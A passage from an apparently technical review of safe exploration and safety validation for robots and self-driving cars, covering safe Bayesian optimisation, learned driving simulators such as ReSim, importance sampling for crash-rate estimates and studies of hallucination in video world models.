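Suppose the ledge is the near side of a trench, and the robot flies across and lands safely at speeds above 8 m/s. Speeds up to 4.47 m/s are also safe, but at speeds in between it falls into the trench. A robot that extends its range in small, safe steps stops at 4.47 m/s. It can't certify a jump to 9 m/s, because its uncertainty band there is still wide. It would need stronger knowledge, such as a trusted formula for the flight across.

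Prajapat and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only plans connected by a continuous chain of safe plans to one the robot has already certified. Every plan in the chain must be safe with the margin $\epsilon$, so a wide margin can also exclude plans that would be reachable with a narrower one. They call the final controller close to optimal only in comparison with this connected set, and a much better controller may exist on the other side of the trench.

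The resulting safety claim covers only the plans certified at the end of exploration. Other plans are not necessarily dangerous, but the model is a poor guide to them. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) measured this limitation in a simulated navigation task. After exploration under various safety thresholds, the learned model was used to predict the probability that randomly chosen controls were safe.

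| Allowed probability of being unsafe during exploration | Mean squared error of the predicted safety probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a number between 0 and 1. The regression method predicts values near zero far from its data, so it probably labelled many safe controls as unsafe. That is the less harmful mistake, but another type of model could just as easily label unsafe controls as safe. Exploration also slowed at bottlenecks, where the true safety probability was close to the threshold and the robot needed very precise estimates to proceed.

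### Other ways to explore safely

Wendl and colleagues assume that the robot already has a cautious policy, for example from a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the cautious one could still take over and keep the total safety cost within a limit. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 3, but it hands over immediately if the estimate is 5. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot gathers data, so the cautious policy takes over less often.

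Researchers trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. A computer controlled the car 60 times per second, and the cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Across five repetitions, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a set of complete models from the Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened cost limit in every one. Each policy must also pass through enough uncertainty, but this requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative. In two simulated tasks, the method stayed within the limit, whereas a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. In a similar race-car test, run three times and starting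 from recorded drives, the car stayed within its limit while improving, and the version with only an average estimate incurred higher costs.

Their safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real system. For a system with four states, a norm bound of 3 and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least about 200 million samples. They report that far fewer are enough in practice. Both race-car tests show that the methods can work on a real machine, but the proofs don't cover these tests because they used neural-network ensembles instead of Gaussian processes.

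Brogat-Motte and colleagues use no prior model of the dynamics. They assume that the probability distribution of the robot's state is Sobolev-smooth, meaning it has enough derivatives of limited overall size. They run each control many times from the same starting conditions and estimate how often the robot ends up in a safe state. This takes a lot of data. In their example of a very smooth system, halving the error takes 8 times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each, or 4,096 times as many runs in total.

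In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter inside a learned model to avoid both failures and situations where an ensemble of networks disagrees. New data make the networks agree in more situations, so the filter becomes less restrictive. The researchers tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It led to at least 100 times fewer failures during training than earlier methods, and the cart failed at most once in each of ten runs. The walker explored less far beyond its initial data.

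| Method | What has to be known beforehand | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues | a safe set with a controller, the kernel and norm bound, a bound on disturbances | violations at any time |
| Wendl and colleagues | a safe policy, the kernel and norm bound, Lipschitz constants | expected total cost of each run |
| Vignola and colleagues | a prior model, the kernel and norm bound, a policy that is safe for every model within the bound | expected total cost of each run |
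| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | a safe control, a way to reset, smoothness and norm bounds | probability of being unsafe at each moment |
| Eisele and colleagues | initial data, a definition of failure | no formal guarantee |

A limit on expected cost does not necessarily limit the probability of harm. In the car tests of Vignola and colleagues, the cost was the energy lost in collisions, so a car could hit a tyre and stay within the limit. The guarantee of Brogat-Motte and colleagues limits the risk at each moment. Neither it nor the shield of Galesloot and colleagues limits the risk that builds up over a whole run.

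### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the warehouse operators had assumed that the stopping distance grows by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second of speed. The test at 1 m/s would then certify speeds up to 4.17 m/s. A test at 4.17 m/s gives a stopping distance of 8.68 metres and certifies speeds up to 4.61 m/s. At 4.61 m/s, the robot needs 10.61 metres to stop and goes over the ledge. The two tests did not reveal that the assumption was wrong, because the stopping distance grew between them by only 2.6 metres for each extra metre per second, which is within the assumed limit of 3.

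An extra test at 3.5 m/s would have exposed the mistake, since the stopping distance grows by 3.8 metres for each extra metre per second between 3.5 and 4.17 m/s. But safe data can refute a smoothness constant, never confirm it. Tests below 4.3 m/s, for example, would look the same whether or not the brakes lock above that speed.

The norm bound $B$ poses the same problem and is harder to interpret. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes exploration overly cautious and too low a bound can make it unsafe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that the bound cannot be tuned in a separate phase, because the robot has to be safe from the first test, and that a very cautious bound can stop exploration. In the braking example, a constant of 50 would be safe, but the robot would need nearly 50 tests instead of three to reach 4.4 m/s. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization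 and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a known norm bound.

One response is to estimate the norm from the data. A fitted function tends to have a lower norm than the true function, so *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the true norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The proof still assumes that the kernel is right. The kernel used above allows only extremely smooth functions, so no value of $B$ is large enough for a system with a discontinuity, such as a collision.

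*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) avoids relying on the kernel by adjusting its safety margin after each test according to whether the test was safe. It therefore guarantees only that the rate of unsafe tests stays within a chosen limit. One experiment allowed 30% of its 50 tests, or 15, to be unsafe. This may be acceptable if an unsafe test spoils a chemical sample, but not if it sends the robot over a ledge.

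Engineers can sometimes derive the constant from physics instead. If the brakes always slow the robot by at least 1 m/s each second, then at speeds up to 5 m/s its stopping distance grows by at most 5 metres for each extra 1 m/s of speed. This is the constant that kept the robot safe. The operators then have to show that the floor will always provide enough grip, which they can test far from the ledge.

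## Driving simulators learned from recorded traffic

Recorded traffic comes from ordinary trips, such as people driving to work or a robotaxi fleet carrying passengers. Nobody chooses these trips for what they will reveal, as a robot chooses its tests when it widens its safe range. Engineers use the recordings to train a world model that predicts the next few seconds of camera images from the recent past and the path the car will take. Some models also predict lidar, a laser scan that measures distances. Engineers can then test driving software inside the model, where crashes don't hurt anyone.

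The recordings contain very few crashes, because drivers try to avoid them. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReSim* that models trained only on careful driving tend to predict safe outcomes even for dangerous actions. When they gave an earlier model, Vista, a path that left the road, its video did not follow the path. This kind of error lets software pass a safety test even if it would drive into a ditch. More recordings of careful driving would not expose this error.

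### Why watching a driver brake is not a test of braking

Even data on common driving actions can mislead a model. Suppose cars pass a parked van 100,000 times, and in 1% of the passes a cyclist is about to pull out from behind it. Drivers can often see the cyclist's helmet over the van, and when they do, they usually brake.

| Situation | Passes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, driver brakes | 950 | 95 |
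| Cyclist, driver doesn't brake | 50 | 40 |
| No cyclist, driver brakes | 990 | 0 |
| No cyclist, driver doesn't brake | 98,010 | 0 |

A car that always braked here would collide in 0.1% of passes, and one that never braked would collide in 0.8%. But if the recordings leave out the cyclist, they show 95 collisions in 1,940 passes with braking (4.9%) and 40 in 98,060 without (0.04%). A model fitted to them predicts that braking makes a collision 120 times as likely.

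Statisticians call this confounding, because an unrecorded cause, the cyclist, affects both the action and the outcome. More recordings would reproduce the same wrong percentages. Good coverage doesn't help either. A policy of never braking has a coverage coefficient of just 1.02, yet the model predicts only a twentieth of the policy's true risk. The coverage bound fails here because it holds only if the recorded state includes everything that matters.

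The error can also make a dangerous action look safe. Drivers cross the centre line to overtake only after checking that the other lane is clear, so in the recordings that lane is nearly always empty when they cross. A model could learn that crossing the line is safe at any time.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) makes the same distinction, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument requires knowing how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse.

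One remedy is to record the driver's reasons. If the data includes the cyclist, the table gives the correct risks directly. Cameras capture many such reasons, but ReSim receives only nine frames from a front camera, covering less than a second, so it has no information about a car in the driver's mirror. Engineers who run a self-driving fleet have an advantage because their software reacts only to its inputs, and they can save all of them. They lose this advantage if they train the model on a summary of the inputs, such as a list of detected objects. Fleet data also contains few bad actions, because the software, like a careful person, rarely takes them.

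The other remedy is to choose actions at random, so that they cannot depend on a hidden hazard. This is unsafe on a public road but easy in a conventional simulator.

### ReSim: adding bad driving from a simulator

Yang and colleagues trained ReSim on clips of 4.9 seconds from three sources:

| Source | Clips | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDV | 4 million | online videos of human driving, without exact paths |
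| NAVSIM | 85,000 | careful human driving with exact paths |
| CARLA | 88,000 | simulated driving with exact paths, about half of it hazardous |

In the hazardous clips, a competent driving program controls the car for one second, and then the car performs a randomly drawn manoeuvre for four seconds. The manoeuvre may be a turn, a forced lane change, or full throttle towards the vehicle ahead with the brakes disabled. These clips make up only about 1% of the collection. Yang and colleagues picked the set of manoeuvres by hand, whereas some later projects direct data collection towards a video model's errors.

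For careful driving, ReSim's predictions could be compared with real events. The model was given the actual paths from 540 recordings in a dataset it had not trained on. The car's path was then estimated from each generated video and its distance from the actual path was measured. ReSim's average error was 0.86, compared with 1.89 for Vista. Real footage scores 0.58 rather than zero because the path estimator is imperfect. A version of ReSim trained without the CARLA clips scored 1.18, so the added data reduced the error by 27%, but most of the improvement over Vista came from other changes.

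No real footage shows what would have happened after a bad action, so 15 people answered 40 questions each, choosing among videos from Vista, ReSim and the version without CARLA clips. ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the given path. The votes are good evidence that the simulated car follows the path, but much weaker evidence about the consequences, such as whether a real car would have stopped at the kerb or rolled over.

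A more practical test used 300 scenes in which one of two driving programs failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each program's plan, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for bad driving, rated the videos. Following the higher-rated plan earned a driving score of 74.1 out of 100, or 69.7 when ReSim was trained without the CARLA clips. Each program alone scored about 47, and always choosing the better plan would have scored 94.2.

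The additional clips clearly help, but using them assumes that consequences in CARLA carry over to real streets. CARLA's physics determines what happens in a collision, and its programmed traffic determines how other drivers respond to a reckless one. ReSim also still makes mistakes. In one published failure, the car wrongly crosses a parapet. In a safety test, an error like this could make a crash look like an uneventful drive.

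### What Waymo has shown

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to generate lidar scans as well as camera images. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by then, but the company says Genie 3's video training lets engineers explore rare situations that the fleet never observed.

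The announcement contains clips of a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, some with lidar scans. It also includes recorded drives that the model continues along new routes. These examples show that the model can produce plausible-looking scenes on request.

Waymo also claims that the simulations are highly realistic, even on new routes, and that they create a more rigorous safety benchmark, but its announcement includes no measurements to support these claims. Engineers could test them by comparing generated lidar with real scans of an object that was absent from the lidar training data, or by repeating a simulated manoeuvre on a test track. The lidar especially needs testing because Genie 3 learned about rare events from two-dimensional videos.

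One proposed use of these simulators is to test whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going. The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the recording does not show.

Testing only exotic events would also be a mistake. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so this doesn't show that rare events are harmless. But handling a hundred simulated tornadoes doesn't establish how often a car crashes per mile, because the simulations don't indicate how often cars encounter tornadoes.

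### How many miles a crash rate needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-event bound, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

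Google's autonomous fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles, so these distances seemed out of reach. Waymo's total has since come close to the smaller figure. But the calculation assumes a fixed failure rate, and developers keep changing the software. Miles driven by an old version count toward a new version's total only if the new version is at least as safe.

Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

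Driving all 275 million miles in a learned simulator isn't practical either. ReSim takes two minutes on one A100 graphics processor to generate four seconds of video, so simulating that distance at 25 miles per hour would take 330 million processor-hours.

### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

Most simulated miles are uneventful, so engineers can save effort by making dangerous encounters more common and then correcting for the change. This is called importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in ordinary traffic, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $c(x)$ the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash probability is

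$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x).$$

The tester draws encounters from $q$ and counts each crash with weight $P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the tested car crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million per trip, so it takes about 100 million ordinary trips to see 100 crashes. If the tester makes a cut-in happen on half of all trips, 2,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the ordinary cut-in rate divided by the test rate, $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$, so the estimated crash probability is $100\times0.00002/2{,}000$, which is again one in a million.

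A good $q$ is hard to find because real encounters consist of many small decisions by many drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let almost all simulated vehicles behave normally. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous move. They trained the network only on these moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

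On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated traffic, but after weighting, the rates matched those from ordinary simulated traffic to within the experiment's precision.

The exploration policy mattered here too. Training rewarded the network for a low-variance estimate of the crash rate, and only runs with crashes added to the measured variance. When the network gathered its own training data, it could improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by gathering the data with a separate, fixed policy that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

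They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The tests took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than ordinary testing would need. But they had simplified the traffic model to keep the number of runs manageable, so the crash rates don't describe real traffic. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests could not reveal failures to detect them.

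An unbiased method can still miss a failure in any one test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes choosing dangerous moves by how often they occur and how likely a simulated human driver is to crash. If the tested car fails in a one-in-a-million situation that people handle easily, this method gives testers no reason to make that situation more common, and a few thousand runs will almost certainly not include it.

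### Why the traffic model has to be right

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they agree on average with those from ordinary simulated traffic. The tester doesn't know the true $P(x)$ and has to use a model of it, $\hat P(x)$. The average weighted result is then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\hat P(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)=\sum_x \hat P(x)\,c(x).$$

The test distribution $q$ cancels, but $\hat P$ remains. If cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 10,000, the test above still gives an estimate of one crash per million trips when the true rate is ten, however many runs it includes. If a crash requires three unusual moves and the model makes each of them ten times too rare, the estimate is a thousand times too low. If the model gives a move zero probability, its weight is zero, so a crash that follows it does not count. *TeraSim* (2025) likewise states that crash rates are accurate only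 if the traffic represents real driving.

Traffic models are least reliable in these unusual situations. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a network on traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The network reproduced normal driving accurately but caused more crashes than happen in real traffic. They added a component that corrects most dangerous moves, and tuned the share it lets through to match real crash statistics. The simulator's match to those statistics is therefore partly a result of this tuning.

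The error can also go the other way. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared recorded accelerations with the means and standard deviations predicted by a network. A normal distribution understated the frequency of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. That implies about 4% of the observations lay that far out, so the factor probably reflects predicted standard deviations that were too small as well as the shape of the tail. A distribution with a heavier tail fitted much better, and Chen and colleagues report that simulations using it produced realistic crash rates without further correction.

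### What a passed test means for a regulator

Suppose a car passes an accelerated test with an estimated rate of fatal crashes at a fifth of the legal limit. The regulator can conclude that this version of the software meets the limit in the simulated traffic. Extending that conclusion to real roads requires a bound on the traffic model's errors. If no dangerous encounter is more than $k$ times as frequent in reality as in the model, and the simulated crashes are realistic, the true rate is at most $k$ times the estimate. In this example, the car still meets the limit if $k$, a coverage coefficient, is at most five.

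The regulator can use new recordings to check how often the simulator produces common events, such as hard braking. For rare events, the regulator can put simulated human drivers in the tested car's place and compare their crash rate with police records, preferably from a town whose records the designers did not use for tuning. Even if the rates match, the model may overestimate some kinds of crash and underestimate others. The tested car may crash in different situations from people, and the model could be wrong about those situations in particular.

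The regulator should also ask who built the simulator. Wang and colleagues point out that a system and its evaluator can fail in the same way if they share data. Liu and colleagues propose tests by a third party that needs no access to the car's software.

A failed test is often easier to interpret than a passed one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) found that an open-source driving system running in simulated traffic could hit an unknown error while replanning its route and get stuck. Engineers can try to reproduce such a fault on a track, and the fault is worth fixing even if it is rare.

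Passing the simulator test could reasonably justify a limited deployment. The first few million miles of driving would directly test the simulator's prediction for injuries, but its prediction for deaths would still depend on the traffic model for hundreds of millions of miles more.

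## A video world model for control tasks: how the way data are collected changes its errors

Recorded traffic comes from a single exploration policy, so engineers can't tell how a different policy would have changed the model. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) fine-tuned the same video model on data from idle, random, expert, human and curiosity-driven behaviour and compared the remaining errors.

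### The data and the model

Their dataset, MMBench2, holds 65,600 simulated trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 control tasks such as walking, grasping, navigating mazes and playing Atari games. It includes every action and reward, and each task has a simulator for collecting more data. They trained the model on 200 tasks and held out the other 10. The training data mix several behaviours, often within one episode. For example, a noisy policy may push a robot off course before an expert policy takes over again, which gives the model data on recovering from mistakes.

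The model has 350 million parameters. Its tokenizer has an encoder that compresses each frame into a code of 4,096 numbers and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next code from recent codes and an action. The dynamics model starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in a few steps, so different noise can lead to different predictions. To predict further ahead, the model uses its own predictions as input, which produces an imagined sequence called a rollout.

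### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what the environment does. They distinguish three kinds.

In a perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer gets the scene wrong before the model predicts anything. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, it may place the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data, so all later predictions are about the wrong maze.

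In an action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The researchers test for this by shuffling the actions among recordings, and they judge that the model ignores the actions if its prediction error rises by less than 10%. Such a model cannot support a safety claim about a new policy, because it predicts nearly the same future whatever the policy does.

In a scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout becomes physically impossible. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play when a player scores. The researchers count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

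### Signals that predict the errors

Hansen and Wang compute three warning signals from the model itself, with no extra training. The tokenizer residual measures how much a predicted code changes when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder compresses it again. Flow instability measures how much the prediction still shifts during the later refinement steps. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. Motion in the scene raises all three, so the researchers divide each signal by the usual amount of motion.

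Across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in absolute value, and rollouts with a high signal were usually less accurate.

Part of this correlation may come from how they measured accuracy, which was by each rollout's improvement over repeating the last frame. In a scene that barely moves, a repeated frame is almost perfect, so it is hard to improve on. The signals are also large in these scenes because they are divided by a small amount of motion. The signals could therefore be partly detecting stillness rather than errors caused by missing data.

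Another of their tests supports this suspicion. It measures how well a signal separates tasks with hallucinations from tasks without them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For divergent rollouts, the three signals score between 0.92 and 0.94, but scene motion alone scores 0.93. The signals detect ignored actions better than motion does, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

Hansen and Wang interpret seed variance as epistemic uncertainty, but *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of variance to represent several possible futures. A robot that collected data wherever seed variance was high might, for example, keep opening a drawer whose contents change from day to day, like the robot watching television static.

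All such signals can also miss a new combination of familiar states and actions. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a model can make a sharp prediction for a state and an action that it has seen separately but never together. They train their model to output an amount of evidence $S$ with each prediction and define its doubt as $2/(2+S)$, so the doubt is 50% with 2 units of evidence and 1% with 198. In one test, the doubt crossed an alarm threshold before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, while the usual measure of spread gave no warning before any fall. By the zero-event bound, the method could still miss up to 14% of such falls. The evidence can also be wrong, because it is a network's output rather than a count of recorded transitions.

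### Fifty new trajectories from each policy

For the main experiment, Hansen and Wang used each policy to collect 50 trajectories per task, on the 10 unseen tasks and on 10 from the original training set, then fine-tuned the tokenizer and the dynamics model on each collection. The curiosity policy uses the model to find action sequences with a high tokenizer residual and carries them out in the simulator. It deliberately takes the agent where the model is likely to be wrong, which would be dangerous on a real machine.

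The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for action sequences with a high predicted reward. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118 on the unseen tasks. The accuracy columns also refer to the unseen tasks. An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means that the squared pixel error falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| New data | Image accuracy (dB) | Rollout gain over a repeated frame (dB) | Planning score, unseen tasks | Planning score, seen tasks |
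|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Idle actions | 34.7 | 0.7 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 2.7 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 2.8 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 3.9 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | 3.0 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| All combined | 37.9 | 4.0 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Random actions made the images much more accurate but did not improve planning on the unseen tasks. One reason is that random actions tend to cancel out. If each action moves an agent by a random amount between −1 and 1, the agent is typically about 6 units from its starting point after 100 steps, whereas a steady push would move it 100 units. Random data therefore contain many different actions but few of the states that matter for the task. They may also contain too few successes for the model to learn to predict reward.

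The planner's starting point may also contribute. The planner starts its search from actions suggested by a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour and tries only 32 sequences in each of three rounds, so its plans probably stay close to those actions. If fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate idle or random actions, planning can get worse even though the predictions have improved. The planner's reliance on the policy could also explain how the model without new data scored 0.276 when its rollouts were far less accurate than a repeated frame.

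Expert data, by contrast, have an advantage in the planning test. A planner that pursues reward mostly visits the same states as an expert, so the test mainly checks the model in those states. Hansen and Wang make this point, and their separate test sets illustrate it. On recordings of experts, the model with expert data had a rollout gain of 2.6 dB and the one with human play had 2.2 dB. On recordings of human play, the gains were 3.0 and 5.6 dB, respectively. A model with expert data could therefore score well on planning and still be unable to predict what happens after a serious mistake.

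The planning scores are also noisy, because they come from three test episodes per task, or 30 per column for each model. If repeated episodes of a task had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two average scores would have a standard error of about 0.08. The 0.20 gap between expert and idle data would then probably be real, but the 0.04 gap between expert and curiosity data could easily be chance. This calculation doesn't include differences between training runs.

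### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "first and foremost" a data-coverage problem. Their experiment does show that data can cause or remove errors, because the fine-tuned models had the same architecture and starting point. A second experiment changed only how often the model trained on existing data. Atari games have long episodes and supplied far more frames than short grasping tasks, so the researchers sampled all tasks equally. Extra training of the dynamics model with equal sampling improved rollout gain by 0.88 dB over the base model, compared with 0.42 dB for an otherwise identical version without it.

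Other evidence for the conclusion is only correlational. Maps of four tasks show that the tokenizer residual is highest where the training data contain few states, especially near the edges of the visited region. But those states may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as collisions with a wall. The number of training frames for a task hardly predicted its hallucinations, with scores of 0.53 and 0.60 for the two kinds tested. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a short recording may show everything a pendulum can do but only a small part of a large maze. Distance to the nearest training data, a more direct measure, scored 0.73 and 0.81, below all three signals.

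Much of the improvement on unseen tasks also came from learning what the new scenes look like. With random data, fine-tuning only the dynamics model left the rollout gain at −11.3 dB, and fine-tuning the tokenizer as well raised it to 2.7 dB. Four existing tokenizers, trained on much larger collections of images, reconstructed the unseen tasks with an accuracy of 32 to 37 dB without any fine-tuning. These results are still consistent with a lack of coverage in the training data, but the data would be missing images rather than actions, and replacing the tokenizer could fix much of the problem. The experiments did not vary the size or architecture of the dynamics model, so they can't show that data matter more than either.

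On the seen tasks, combining all five collections gave a planning score of 0.308, lower than human play (0.384) and even idle actions (0.316). The test may be too noisy to rank these, but it shows no benefit from five times as much new data.

Hansen and Wang caution that their results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a real robot arm. They trained video models on six hours each of human demonstrations, human play and the robot's own play. During its own play, the robot attempted tasks proposed by another AI model, such as pushing or stacking an object, and often failed.

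The three models predicted successful attempts about equally well. For missed grasps, a measure of visual error was 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations, 0.071 for human play and 0.066 for robot play. The models trained on human data most often erred by predicting success when the real robot failed. ReSim's hazardous clips are meant to correct the same kind of error.

Yin and colleagues then used the models to predict the success rates of 18 other robot policies. Predictions from a model trained on robot play correlated with the real rates at 0.88. Training on human play gave the worst predictions, although human play was among the best sources in Hansen and Wang's experiment. Yin and colleagues suggest that people playing freely with objects behave too differently from the policies being judged. Variety alone is therefore not enough. The robot played within limits that prevented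 drastic movements, so its data would not support claims about policies that make such movements.

### Why accurate images and high scores don't establish safety

Image accuracy gives every pixel the same weight, but a hazard may occupy very few pixels. Suppose a predicted frame is perfect except that it omits an 8-by-8-pixel obstacle that differs from the background by half the full brightness range. At the resolution of MMBench2, this frame has an accuracy of 35 dB, about the same as the fine-tuned models in the table, but a robot that relied on it could drive into the obstacle.

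Accurate images don't guarantee good planning either. With idle data, the squared pixel error on unseen tasks fell by a factor of roughly 50, but the planning score also fell, from 0.276 to 0.163.

A task score can reward progress enough to outweigh harm, so a high score does not show that an agent is safe. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator and compared it with DreamerV3, a widely used method for learning in a world model. Their agent had a higher average reward (476 against 375) and drove farther (502 metres against 391), but its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449). Crash intensity per metre driven was about equal for the two agents, so the higher reward came with no clear improvement in safety.

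Hansen and Wang make no safety claim, and their 30 test episodes are too few to support one. Even if none of the episodes had an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### WAKER: collecting data where the model is worst

WAKER, an earlier method from *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023), is designed to limit a model's worst error instead of its average error. The paper considers a robot that may face many environments, such as terrains of different steepness. The robot explores without a reward and receives its task later, as in the reward-free exploration of Jin and colleagues.

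Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real environment and $\hat\pi$ the best in the model. Write $V$ for a policy's real value and $\hat V$ for its value in the model. Then the regret of $\hat\pi$ is

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

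The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The other two are differences between a policy's real and predicted value, so the simulation lemma bounds them. Let $\varepsilon_\theta$ be the largest average one-step error that any policy can encounter in the model of environment $\theta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later rewards, the worst regret over all environments and tasks is at most

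$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_\theta\varepsilon_\theta .$$

Reducing the largest error therefore reduces the worst possible regret. The G-criterion for flight tests also targets the worst prediction. The largest error would limit how wrong a predicted probability of harm could be. But the bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible total reward is 100, and guaranteeing a regret below 10 requires an error below 0.00025.

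WAKER estimates $\varepsilon_\theta$ from the disagreement among several networks along imagined rollouts. For each new episode, it picks an environment at random with probability 20% and otherwise favours environments with high estimated error. An exploration policy then seeks out situations where the networks disagree most.

Rigter and colleagues tested the resulting models in 100 randomly chosen environments and averaged the 10 worst results. On a block-sorting task, WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 when data came equally from all environments. Collecting data only in the most complex environment scored 0.24, since the model also has to be accurate in the others. When random actions replaced the exploration policy, WAKER scored 0.01, so choosing the right environment was of little use unless the robot also took informative actions in it.

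The theory assumes that the encoder keeps everything from the past that affects the future, and a perceptual hallucination violates this assumption. If the encoder maps two different mazes to the same code, no dynamics model can predict both correctly, and networks that all receive this code may make the same wrong prediction.

Disagreement can also be low because an imagined rollout has drifted back towards familiar states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this drift on four simulated tasks, using models of the same type as WAKER's. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to return to familiar ones, even when the real system would not have. The networks then agreed again, although the rollout was wrong. WAKER could therefore underestimate the error in an environment and collect too little data there. It starts its imagined rollouts from recorded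 states, which should limit the drift but doesn't rule it out.

### Exploring the edge of what a model knows

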